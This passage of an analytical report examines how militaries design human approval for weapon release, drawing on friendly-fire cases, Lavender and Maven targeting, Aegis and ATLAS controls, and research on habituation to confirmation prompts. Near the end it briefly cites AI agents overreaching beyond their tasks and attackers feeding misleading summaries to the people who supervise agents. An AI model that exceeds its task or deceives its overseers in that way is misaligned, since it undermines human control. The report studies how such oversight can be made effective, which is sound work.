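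A few more seconds with the same displays might therefore have changed nothing. But Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, says that at least one operator on board had received a positive IFF reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar picked the aircraft up again, the crew labelled it a hostile missile. A hold would have helped if it had required someone to search for earlier replies from that aircraft. The navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him.

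The case for a pause is stronger for the second jet. At 11.25 p.m., the minute the firing began, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A required recheck between the two engagements would have given the warning a chance to reach the person firing, if somebody had passed it on. The navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives.

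### Friendly fire in the Iran war

*Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the United States has lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war. Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait at the start of March, and all six crew members survived. Central Command initially attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. People familiar with the incident later said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones (AVweb, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*), but US officials had not publicly confirmed this.

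*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots told state television in June that their raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion. If they are right, the Kuwaiti pilot had reason to expect hostile jets as well as drones, and a short wait without better identification might not have helped. But if one pilot did fire three times, a recheck after the first shot could have saved two aircraft.

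The fourth loss was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, just after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at nearby shipping and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command has not published how long the other crew had to decide or what their sensors showed, so nobody outside the investigation can yet judge whether a few more seconds would have saved the jet.

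## Approving targets one at a time or in batches

A time budget shows how long people have before release, but they can make some decisions much earlier. A commander might approve an attack on an ammunition store a week before the aircraft takes off, or approve attacks on forty stores with one signature. Whoever specifies the control therefore has to decide what a single approval covers. That choice determines how many decisions people make and how long before impact they make them.

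### What one approval can cover

The narrowest approval covers a single release, so the crew must ask again before dropping a second bomb. A commander can also approve a target and let the crew choose when to strike, or approve a list of targets. The widest approval covers a class of object within a set area and time, such as any armoured vehicle in a particular valley before dawn. Any decision that authorises strikes on several targets, or repeated attacks on one, is a batch approval.

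| The approval covers | What the approver can know | What may change before the weapon lands |
|---|---|---|
| One release | What the target is and who is near it now | Whatever happens during the weapon's flight |
| One target | What the building is for and who normally uses it | Who is inside, and whether the enemy still uses it |
| A list | The same for each entry, but only if someone reads each file | Any entry, and the list itself if staff add to it |
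| A class in an area and period | The description, the weapon's test results and the expected traffic | Which objects turn up, and how many are civilian |

The half-life formula for escaping targets also describes how approvals go out of date. Suppose half of the 200 buildings on a list change use or occupants within a year in a way that would alter the decision. About 11 approvals will be out of date after a month and 59 after six months. Information about a person's location goes out of date much faster. If half of the men at home leave within four hours, 8% will have left after half an hour and 29% after two hours. A headquarters can reasonably approve a building's military purpose weeks ahead, but it needs to check who is inside shortly before release.

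Someone who approves a class of targets doesn't know how many objects the weapon will encounter. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for an armoured vehicle. If 1,000 civilian lorries drive through a valley, it will attack about two. If refugees start using the road and the number of lorries rises to 5,000, it will attack about ten, although neither the weapon nor the approval has changed. A cap on the number of engagements, one of the limits in the Geneva working draft, would at least restrict the damage.

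### Lavender and the list of 37,000 people

The best-known allegations of batch approval concern Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence officers used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It compared their data, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, with data on known members. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

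According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had identified membership correctly in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For a suspected junior militant, the only remaining check was the 20-second one mentioned earlier, to confirm that the target was a man. One senior officer who did these checks said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

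The officers also said that in the first weeks the army approved civilian deaths as a batch, permitting up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant without weighing each case separately. The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, contrasts this with the US-led campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten said that in that campaign a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure, and that he needed special permission for it from the head of US Central Command.

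On this account, an officer approved each person individually, but checking the person's sex could not catch most of the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked a man who had the same name as a militant, or a civil defence worker with similar communication patterns. The senior officer said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. All of these people would pass the check, so the decision that mattered was to trust the whole list on the basis of the sample.

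Checking a sample lets staff estimate how many names on a list are wrong, but not which ones. If they checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the usual 95% margin would put the error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%. For a list of 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors, with a central estimate of 3,700. An approver who signed the list would knowingly accept about that many mistaken nominations, but not necessarily that many deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on it.

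The list also changed after the army had approved its use. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. The 90% figure is weak evidence about these people, because their data look less like a militant's. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He added them to Where's Daddy?, a tracking system that alerted officers when a marked person came home.

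Even a correct name could lead to a wrongful strike if the information about the man's location was out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes a +972 source who said he had attacked a house many times when the target was not at home. Abraham attributes such cases to officers not verifying the information in real time. A final check that the man was there would have addressed this error, but a longer look at his file would not.

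Some of the officers defended the method. One told Abraham that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. The senior officer put more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had argued in a 2021 book that people were a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets.

A more thorough review, at ten minutes for each of the 37,000 names, would have taken about 6,200 hours, or just over ten days for 50 analysts on twelve-hour shifts. But the army was often waiting for these men to come home anyway, so analysts could have done much of the checking then without delaying a strike.

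The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with another claim that the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war. Accounts from six people also cannot establish how every targeting room worked.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejects the whole account. The IDF (2024) set out its official procedure in a statement that it updated in October 2026. The procedure requires a trained analyst to identify every target and independently examine any suggestion from software. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedure also requires a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbids strikes "on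 a category basis". The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

If officers follow this procedure, at least three people take part, and the person who identifies a target does not decide whether to attack it. But the statement mostly describes the rules, while Abraham's sources describe what they say they did. Even if the rules treat a database as only an aid, its output can effectively determine decisions in a unit whose superiors keep demanding more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

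Audit logs could resolve much of the dispute by showing how long analysts kept each file open, which sources they consulted and how many names they rejected. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second check was.

The software is not responsible for the policy in either account. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch stresses that people decide how to use such systems. If the officers are right, people chose the threshold, accepted the 10% error rate and set the limit on civilian deaths.

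### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

In the United States, Project Maven has supplied targeting software since 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) writes that Maven includes both image recognition models and the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The system puts information from drones, radar, satellites and text reports on one display to speed up decisions.

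The 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi shows that approving a specific target may guarantee little. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not published the results of a second review. The commander approved an attack on one vehicle at a particular moment, but the public record doesn't show what he knew about the people inside.

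US officials have rarely tied Maven to particular strikes. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, was the first to do so publicly, after strikes in Iraq. She said computer vision had helped identify "where there might be threats". The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

Maven's goals include finding more targets and completing the targeting cycle faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defence wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which secures its use across the US military. American forces used Maven in the war on Iran.

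The first day's average in that war, one target every 86 seconds, would be the time spent on each approval only if a single desk handled all 1,000 targets. Seven desks working around the clock could give each target ten minutes, and fifty could give each 72 minutes. Throughput is therefore weak evidence of haste unless the force also reports how many people were approving targets.

The average also makes the approvals look more hasty than they were if staff had already vetted the targets. But if that vetting is out of date, the risk is greater than the average suggests. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 targets have changed use since anyone last checked. The force will then strike 20 wrong places, even if the final approver spends an hour reading each old file. The girls' school in Iran may have been such a case.

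Striking all 1,000 targets in one day also removes the chance to learn from early errors, because most of the weapons land before anyone has assessed the first mistake. If the force struck ten targets a day for 100 days, it would still make the same 20 errors unless someone intervened, but the first few could prompt a review of the remaining targets.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

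### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Advocates of AI targeting say it makes strikes more accurate. To examine this claim, Shabibi compared Airwars' records for Somalia from the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven reached a US special forces base there. Airwars compiles these records from official statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media and military documents obtained through freedom of information requests, according to The Intercept (2020). Bot Mutiny gives the main results, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

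| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate per strike for about 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is also weaker, because it comes from comparing about 9 harmful strikes in the first period with just over 30 in the second, and the difference could be due to chance.

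The figures don't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the rules for strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike.

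The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. Early Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Bot Mutiny cites at second hand. It is unclear whether this figure applies to Somalia, because the models' first training data came from drone footage of that country.

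The counts are open to dispute. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns, mainly about data for 2023, that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The minimum deaths for the two periods add up to 104. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91 for all years when it counts only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, so the comparison of the two periods probably includes some less certain reports.

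Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The data support this and count against confident claims that the software protected civilians in Somalia. They are also compatible with Maven having had no effect on the harm from each strike.

### Watching the system instead of approving each strike

If approvers often add little, a force could give them a different job, as Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, proposes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and a soldier in a combat zone has to judge a white van from cues such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide the soldier, a model can use them too, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

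Santoro argues that a situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too unfamiliar for one tired operator with seconds to decide. This is his answer to the objection, often raised, that combat is too varied for a model to learn. He would have commanders and lawyers decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer wrongful attacks, so that the balance does not vary with whoever is on duty. Operators would watch for signs of systemic failure, such as engagements drifting from the expected pattern, and step in when they saw them.

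The shootdowns described above give this argument some support. The computers on USS Vincennes had the correct altitude for the airliner when the crew did not, and a narrower definition of an enemy missile in Patriot's software might have prevented the Tornado shootdown. A monitor would also have had 11 days after that shootdown to question Patriot's classifications before the system mistook Lieutenant White's jet for a missile, although of a different kind.

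But Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses", and some approvers have more. An analyst may be able to telephone a unit on the ground or request a new picture of the building. A designer who accepts Santoro's point about the white van could give the approver another source of information instead of removing the approval.

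Monitoring also works only after some errors have happened. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrongful strikes to 10%, and monitors halt the system after confirming three. On average, the third will occur at the thirtieth strike. If confirmation takes two days and the force carries out 100 strikes a day, another 200 strikes will happen before the halt, about 20 of them wrongful. A single error, such as one outdated file on a school, may never form a pattern that monitors can detect.

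The monitors also need to find out when a strike has gone wrong. For Somalia, the archived Airwars summary lists 5 civilian deaths that US forces had confirmed, while Airwars estimated 91 to 167. If Airwars is roughly right, a monitor who relied on official findings would have missed most of the deaths.

Supporters of approving each attack separately also have a legal argument. If Sari is right that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, a good average across many strikes doesn't satisfy it. Santoro correctly notes that Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every use of force, but the directive is US policy and does not remove duties under the law of war.

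Approving each target separately also identifies a person who chose to attack a particular building. Santoro would extend responsibility to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind a system, using military law's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. That could be fairer than blaming an officer who had 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, but investigators might then find many people who each contributed a little and no one who decided that the building was a lawful target.

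The time available affects which argument should carry more weight. When a missile is seconds away, monitoring the system may be the only useful job for a person. When the target is a building or a man asleep at home, there is usually time for someone to examine the individual case, and the force can monitor the system as well. If the force still approves such targets by list, the approval should have an expiry date, fix the threshold that produced the names, require fresh approval for additions, and state which facts the crew must check again before release.

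## Designing the consent control

Once a force has decided what one approval covers, it has to build the switch, key or screen a person uses to give that approval. The control is hard to change later. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so buyers should examine them before awarding a contract.

### Switches, keys and held buttons

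Physical controls mainly prevent slips, because each one makes release depend on a movement that people rarely make by accident.

| Control | Slip it prevents | Slip it misses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded switch | Knocking the switch, or reaching for its neighbour | Lifting the right guard with the wrong target selected | One extra hand movement |
| Key | Any press while the key is out or turned off | Any press while the key is on | A moment if the key is in the lock, longer if someone has to fetch it |
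| Separate arm and fire actions | A stray press on the fire button before arming | A stray press after arming | One extra action, or none at the last moment if the crew arms early |
| Press-and-hold button | A knock or a brief touch | A steady press on the wrong control | The length of the hold |
| Two-handed control | A stray movement of one hand | A deliberate press with the wrong target selected | Little, once both hands are free |

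These drawbacks are small for a single target. A one-second hold would take about 2% of the 45 seconds available to the ship's crew in the earlier example. If ten drones arrive together and each needs its own release, the holds take ten seconds in total. Nuclear missile crews use simultaneous action for a different purpose. Air Force Global Strike Command requires them to turn a key and several switches at the same time so that one person cannot launch alone.

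Two controls protect less than they appear to if crews learn to operate them as one. Suppose an operator hits each of two switches by accident once in 10,000 uses. If the accidents were independent, both would happen together once in 100 million uses. But tank gunners learn to work their switches by muscle memory so they can keep their eyes on the gunsight, as Breaking Defense (2020) describes. A gunner who has practised arming and firing as one movement can accidentally do both together.

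### How USS Saratoga fired by mistake

On 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise, the American aircraft carrier Saratoga fired two missiles at the Turkish warship Muavenet. The missiles killed five people, including the captain, and seriously injured 13. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* (2021) shows that the firing crew completed separate arming, authorising and firing actions before the missiles launched.

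Officers in the ship's control room had decided at short notice to simulate an attack. They had sailors woken to operate the missile system but did not tell them it was a drill. At 11.54 p.m. the order to "arm and tune" reached the missile mount. One sailor asked whether this was real, and the operator relaying the orders said yes without checking. A sailor then moved the switches at the launcher from safe to armed. The firing operator assigned missiles, pressed "firing authorized", chose a two-missile salvo, announced that he was preparing to fire and pressed the button. The first missile launched more than ten minutes after the arming order.

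The sailors had time for further checks, but the firing operator had no independent way to find out whose ship he was aiming at. The officers knew the ship was friendly, but did not know that "arm and tune" was an order to prepare for live firing. If one of those officers had needed to turn a key before anything could launch, he would probably have asked why a drill required it. A consent control therefore works best when the person operating it has enough information to know when to refuse.

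The navy's court of inquiry recommended standard wording, checklists, repeating orders back, and equipment that would let the officers stop a firing. Repeating orders alone would not have been enough, since both sides could have repeated "arm and tune" while meaning different things by it.

The accident also led the navy to keep weapons further from readiness, according to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, from a set of navy training slides that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. In *Weapon Posture 3*, the most restrictive setting, the captain holds the firing devices and the crew may need several hours to make the weapons ready. In *Weapon Posture 2*, authorised crew members hold the devices and preparation may take several minutes. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices are in place and the crew needs to do very little to fire.

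These settings can prevent a repeat of the Saratoga accident more reliably than another button, because a sailor who wrongly believes he is under attack has no firing device to use. But the navy acknowledged in *Weapon Postures & ROE* that they may make it harder for a ship to defend itself. It also counted more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents after introducing the settings, but without a comparable count from before, that figure doesn't show whether they helped.

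### The fire-inhibit key on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system has a key that disconnects a ship's weapons. When the key is out, or turned so that its light shows red, no voltage can reach the launch circuit, so a software fault can't fire a missile. Turning the key so that the light shows green makes the weapons live. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the key in *Army of None* after watching crews use it in a simulator at the navy's Aegis training centre.

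Aegis has four settings, which a captain can apply to different kinds of threat.

| Setting | Who decides to fire | Launch time in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The crew, who also work out how to engage the target | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | A person, after the computer has done part of that work | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | A person, after the computer has done more of it | Not stated |
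| Auto-Special | The computer, unless a person stops it | A few heartbeats |

Auto-Special is a veto step in the software, but in the demonstration the officer kept the key on red until the captain ordered him to turn it, and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. This gave the crew something close to a consent step in a fraction of the time that manual firing takes. The crew also showed that they could destroy the missile in flight, which gives a captain a way to meet the duty to cancel an attack.

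Turning the key to green gives consent for a period, not for a particular target. During that period, Auto-Special can fire at anything that matches its rules, including an airliner that the computer has misclassified. Turning the key back after each shot keeps the period short. When crews reach a new region, they also test the rules with the key on red to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them.

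*Army of None* credits such habits with preventing a repeat of the Vincennes disaster on any Aegis ship for nearly thirty years. USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, has since shot down an American jet. The demonstration was also far easier than a battle, with one simulated target at a time. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that a watch of ten or twelve people can miss incoming missiles while also directing fighters and fighting patrol boats.

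### ATLAS and Super aEgis II

The US Army also planned to separate the computer from the firing circuit in ATLAS, a targeting aid for armoured vehicles that finds possible targets and aims the gun. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said in the same article that the soldier "would have to depress the palm switch to initiate firing", because otherwise the firing pin would never reach the weapon.

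C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes what the gunner would do before pressing that switch. A touchscreen shows pictures of detected threats down the left side and a large view of whatever the gun is pointing at. The crew can add objects to the list or delete them. Once the gunner chooses one, ATLAS turns the gun towards it, and he looks through the sight, the vehicle's most detailed close-up sensor, before deciding whether to fire. This consent step gives him new information when he needs it.

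The army valued speed because the side that sees its enemy and fires first usually survives a tank battle. *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), which describes an army video, reports that crews could engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. If one engagement normally took 15 seconds, it would then take five. Adding a three-second look through the sight would bring it to eight, still almost twice as fast as before.

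Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, objected that the army could easily remove the approval later. The palm switch offers limited protection against this, because a motor could press it in place of a hand. Russell also worried that a gunner under pressure would fire without looking. A designer could reduce that risk by keeping the trigger locked until the sight has stayed on the target for a second or two, but no sensor can detect whether the gunner has judged what he saw.

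Buyers sometimes ask for a human consent step. The maker of Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find and track targets by itself, said its customers wanted one before the gun fired. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that the firm did not expect such a step to put buyers off.

### If nobody answers

Every prompt needs a rule for silence. If the operator doesn't answer, the system can hold, fire or pass the question to someone else.

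Suppose the operator leaves 20 of the earlier example's 200 nominations unanswered, and that, as in the whole set, one in ten is wrong. Firing on silence would cause 2 wrongful strikes, while holding would lose up to 18 valid engagements. If *u* is the share of unanswered nominations that are wrong, holding is better when

*W*/*V* > (1 − *u*) / *u*

The threshold here is 9, which seems to favour firing in many cases. But operators often hesitate because something looks wrong, and if 10 of the 20 unanswered nominations were wrong, the threshold would fall to 1. The calculation also counts every held target as lost, although the system could put a building back in the queue. An unanswered prompt does nothing to meet the legal duty to verify a target.

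Commercial AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major platforms have converged on making an agent pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Such a pause can be more dangerous in weapon release, because people may die if an interceptor is delayed, which is rarely true of a purchase order.

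A weapon that faces both slow and fast threats can use different rules for each. An Aegis captain could require a person to act before the ship fires at aircraft, which may be airliners, and let the computer fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. This works only if the system classifies targets correctly. Under such a scheme, Patriot's mistaking the British Tornado for a missile would have put the jet in the category that the system fires at unless a person stops it.

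### Experiments on consent and veto

Researchers have compared consent and veto controls in simulators since the early 2000s. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested how many remotely operated vehicles one person could control while searching for targets. Performance was clearly better with consent than with manual control or a veto.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested four levels of computer help for one operator managing four simulated armed drones, which had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. The highest level, a veto arrangement, did best on several measures but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target, a problem that a force might have missed if it looked only at the overall results.

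Most of the drones' waiting time came from operators not realising that something needed their attention, and removing the need to press a button does little about that. A display meant to help by predicting busy periods produced the worst performance, because operators tried to rearrange every drone's schedule at once and became overwhelmed. Cummings had already seen signs of automation bias in tests of a display for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight.

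People may stay more alert when they make the final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, after the computer had found and identified the target, than when the computer did everything. This supports leaving release to the pilot, although responding quickly on a monitoring task is not the same as judging a target correctly.

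Consent can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation would carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They missed the second kind most often, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. The pilots were qualified and familiar with the type of aircraft, so inexperience can't explain the problem.

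*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested three ways of controlling an AI agent in office-style software, not weapons. Some participants approved the agent's actions one at a time, some relied on automatic handling, and others wrote rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task called for, than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). But those who approved each action still let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

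Only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules, and none of them was deciding whether to fire a missile. The result is still relevant to Aegis, where the captain also approves rules in advance. Aegis officers start drafting their rules months before a deployment and test them with the weapons disconnected. If the rules in the study failed because participants had not foreseen what the agent would do, that preparation is the part of the Aegis practice worth copying.

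### When consent should lapse

The half-life formula can also set an expiry time for each approval. If half of the targets change in a relevant way within time *h*, and the commander accepts a chance *x* that a given target has changed, consent can last for

*t* = *h* · log₂(1 / (1 − *x*))

With *x* at 5%, consent lasts for about 7% of the half-life. It would lapse after 44 seconds for a parked lorry with a half-life of ten minutes, after 18 minutes for a man at home with a half-life of four hours, and after 27 days for a building whose use has a half-life of a year. An aircraft that takes half an hour to reach the man's house would need new consent on arrival.

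Some changes should cancel consent at once, however recent it is. For example, the sensor may lose the target and find it again (as happened on the Gettysburg), the computer may reclassify the target, or people may walk into the area the weapon will hit. Consent should also apply to the object and not merely to its track number, which can pass to another aircraft, as it did in the Vincennes case.

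The designer can specify how far a target may move, or how long contact may drop, before the system has to request consent again. Cancelling consent after every flicker of the sensor would make the weapon useless and fill the screen with prompts, which soon lose their effect. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, checks a human-approved action against its rules once more, using the latest information, before letting it run. A weapon could do the same in the last second before release, and hold if anything important had changed.

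### What the operator must see

At the moment of consent, the screen should show the object the weapon will hit, how old the picture is, who is nearby and how much time remains. It should also show whether the weapon is live, information that Saratoga's officers lacked. Olson and Sarter's results suggest that the screen should also show what the machine will do next. If one press authorises two missiles and a second attack if the first attack misses, the operator needs to see that before pressing.

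The display must also keep the pictures in a fixed order while the gunner chooses. If ATLAS rearranged its list whenever the sensor found a new threat, he could touch the wrong picture as the list moved. Fixing the order would prevent that mistake without adding any delay.

Colour may also affect when soldiers fire. Scharre told Breaking Defense that soldiers would probably shoot when they shouldn't if ATLAS outlined objects in bright red cross-hairs, and that yellow would encourage caution if training also stressed that they would answer for wrongful deaths. He cited no test of this, but an army could test it cheaply in a simulator before choosing a colour.

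A summary is quicker to read than the evidence behind it, but it can hide errors. Google DeepMind expects attackers to show harmless-looking summaries to people who supervise AI agents, exploiting their trust in the machine, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Even without an attacker, a targeting screen can mislead the operator if it reduces a blurred picture and an old report to the words "ammunition store". The operator should be able to open the picture and the report from the same screen, and the designer has to include the time this takes in the time budget.

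The consent control can let a person change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Amazon's platform for AI agents, for example, lets a person confirm an action or take back control and change its details. With a similar control, an officer who accepts the target but sees children near one end of the building could move the aim point or postpone the strike. If the only buttons are "approve" and "reject", he must either accept a bad plan or lose a valid target.

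## Keeping confirmation from becoming a reflex

A screen can show the target, the age of the picture and the people nearby, and still fail because the operator has stopped looking at it. People pay less attention to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence, an effect called habituation. Confirmation prompts are especially prone to it because the same person answers the same question many times, nearly always the same way.

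### How a prompt turns into a habit

The first time an operator sees a prompt, he reads it, compares it with what he meant to do and presses "yes". *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain then keeps a model of the prompt and automatically compares each new prompt with it. If the two look alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen, without deciding to.

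Because the answer is always "yes", the operator learns to give it automatically. Pressing "fire" and pressing "yes" become one movement, as arming and firing can for a practised gunner. The operator still presses twice but decides only once, before the first press, so the prompt no longer gives him a chance to notice a slip.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, describe the strength of such a habit with a number *H* between 0 and 1. After each prompt,

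new *H* = *H* + α · (*a* − *H*)

where *a* is 1 if the person gives the habitual answer and 0 if not, and α is the speed of learning. Each habitual answer closes a fixed share of the gap to 1, and each different answer removes the same share of the habit.

Suppose a share *q* of nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches every one. After *n* prompts, the expected strength of his habit is (1 − *q*) · (1 − (1 − α)^*n*). The table uses an α of 0.05, one of three values that Wang and colleagues tried. They chose these values rather than measuring them, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

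| Share of nominations that are wrong | Habit after 10 prompts | After 60 prompts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The habit of confirming therefore grows faster and becomes stronger when errors are rare. The real effect is probably worse, because a reviewer who misses an error confirms again, which strengthens the habit.

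Careful reading can also seem like a waste of time when errors are rare. If reading a nomination properly takes 20 seconds and one in 100 is wrong, the reviewer spends about 33 minutes reading for each error found. If one in 1,000 is wrong, he spends more than five and a half hours.

### How quickly people stop reading

Vance and colleagues measured the loss of attention directly. They scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days and tracked their eyes while they looked at 260 pictures a day, a mix of security warnings and ordinary software screens. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of points where a person's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

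To test whether people who look less at warnings also make worse choices, the researchers ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app wanted permission to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. At the start they refused 87% of the apps that requested one of these. By the end, students who always saw the same screen design refused only 55%, although they had seen an average of just five warnings a day.

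More than a third of those warnings listed a dangerous permission, so people can habituate even when true alarms are common. The students were still concerned about these permissions when the experiment ended, rating their concern at 6 out of 7.

They may instead have learned that accepting a dangerous app did them no harm. But their odds of refusing roughly doubled after a day or more away. Habituation predicts this recovery, whereas a settled belief that accepting the apps was harmless would probably have survived the break. The estimate is rough, though, and is consistent with a range of effect sizes.

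Wang and colleagues analysed 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 doctors during their normal work at a hospital in Singapore. The alert reminded doctors to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It reappeared whenever someone opened the patient's record, until a doctor either ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one. The average handling time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

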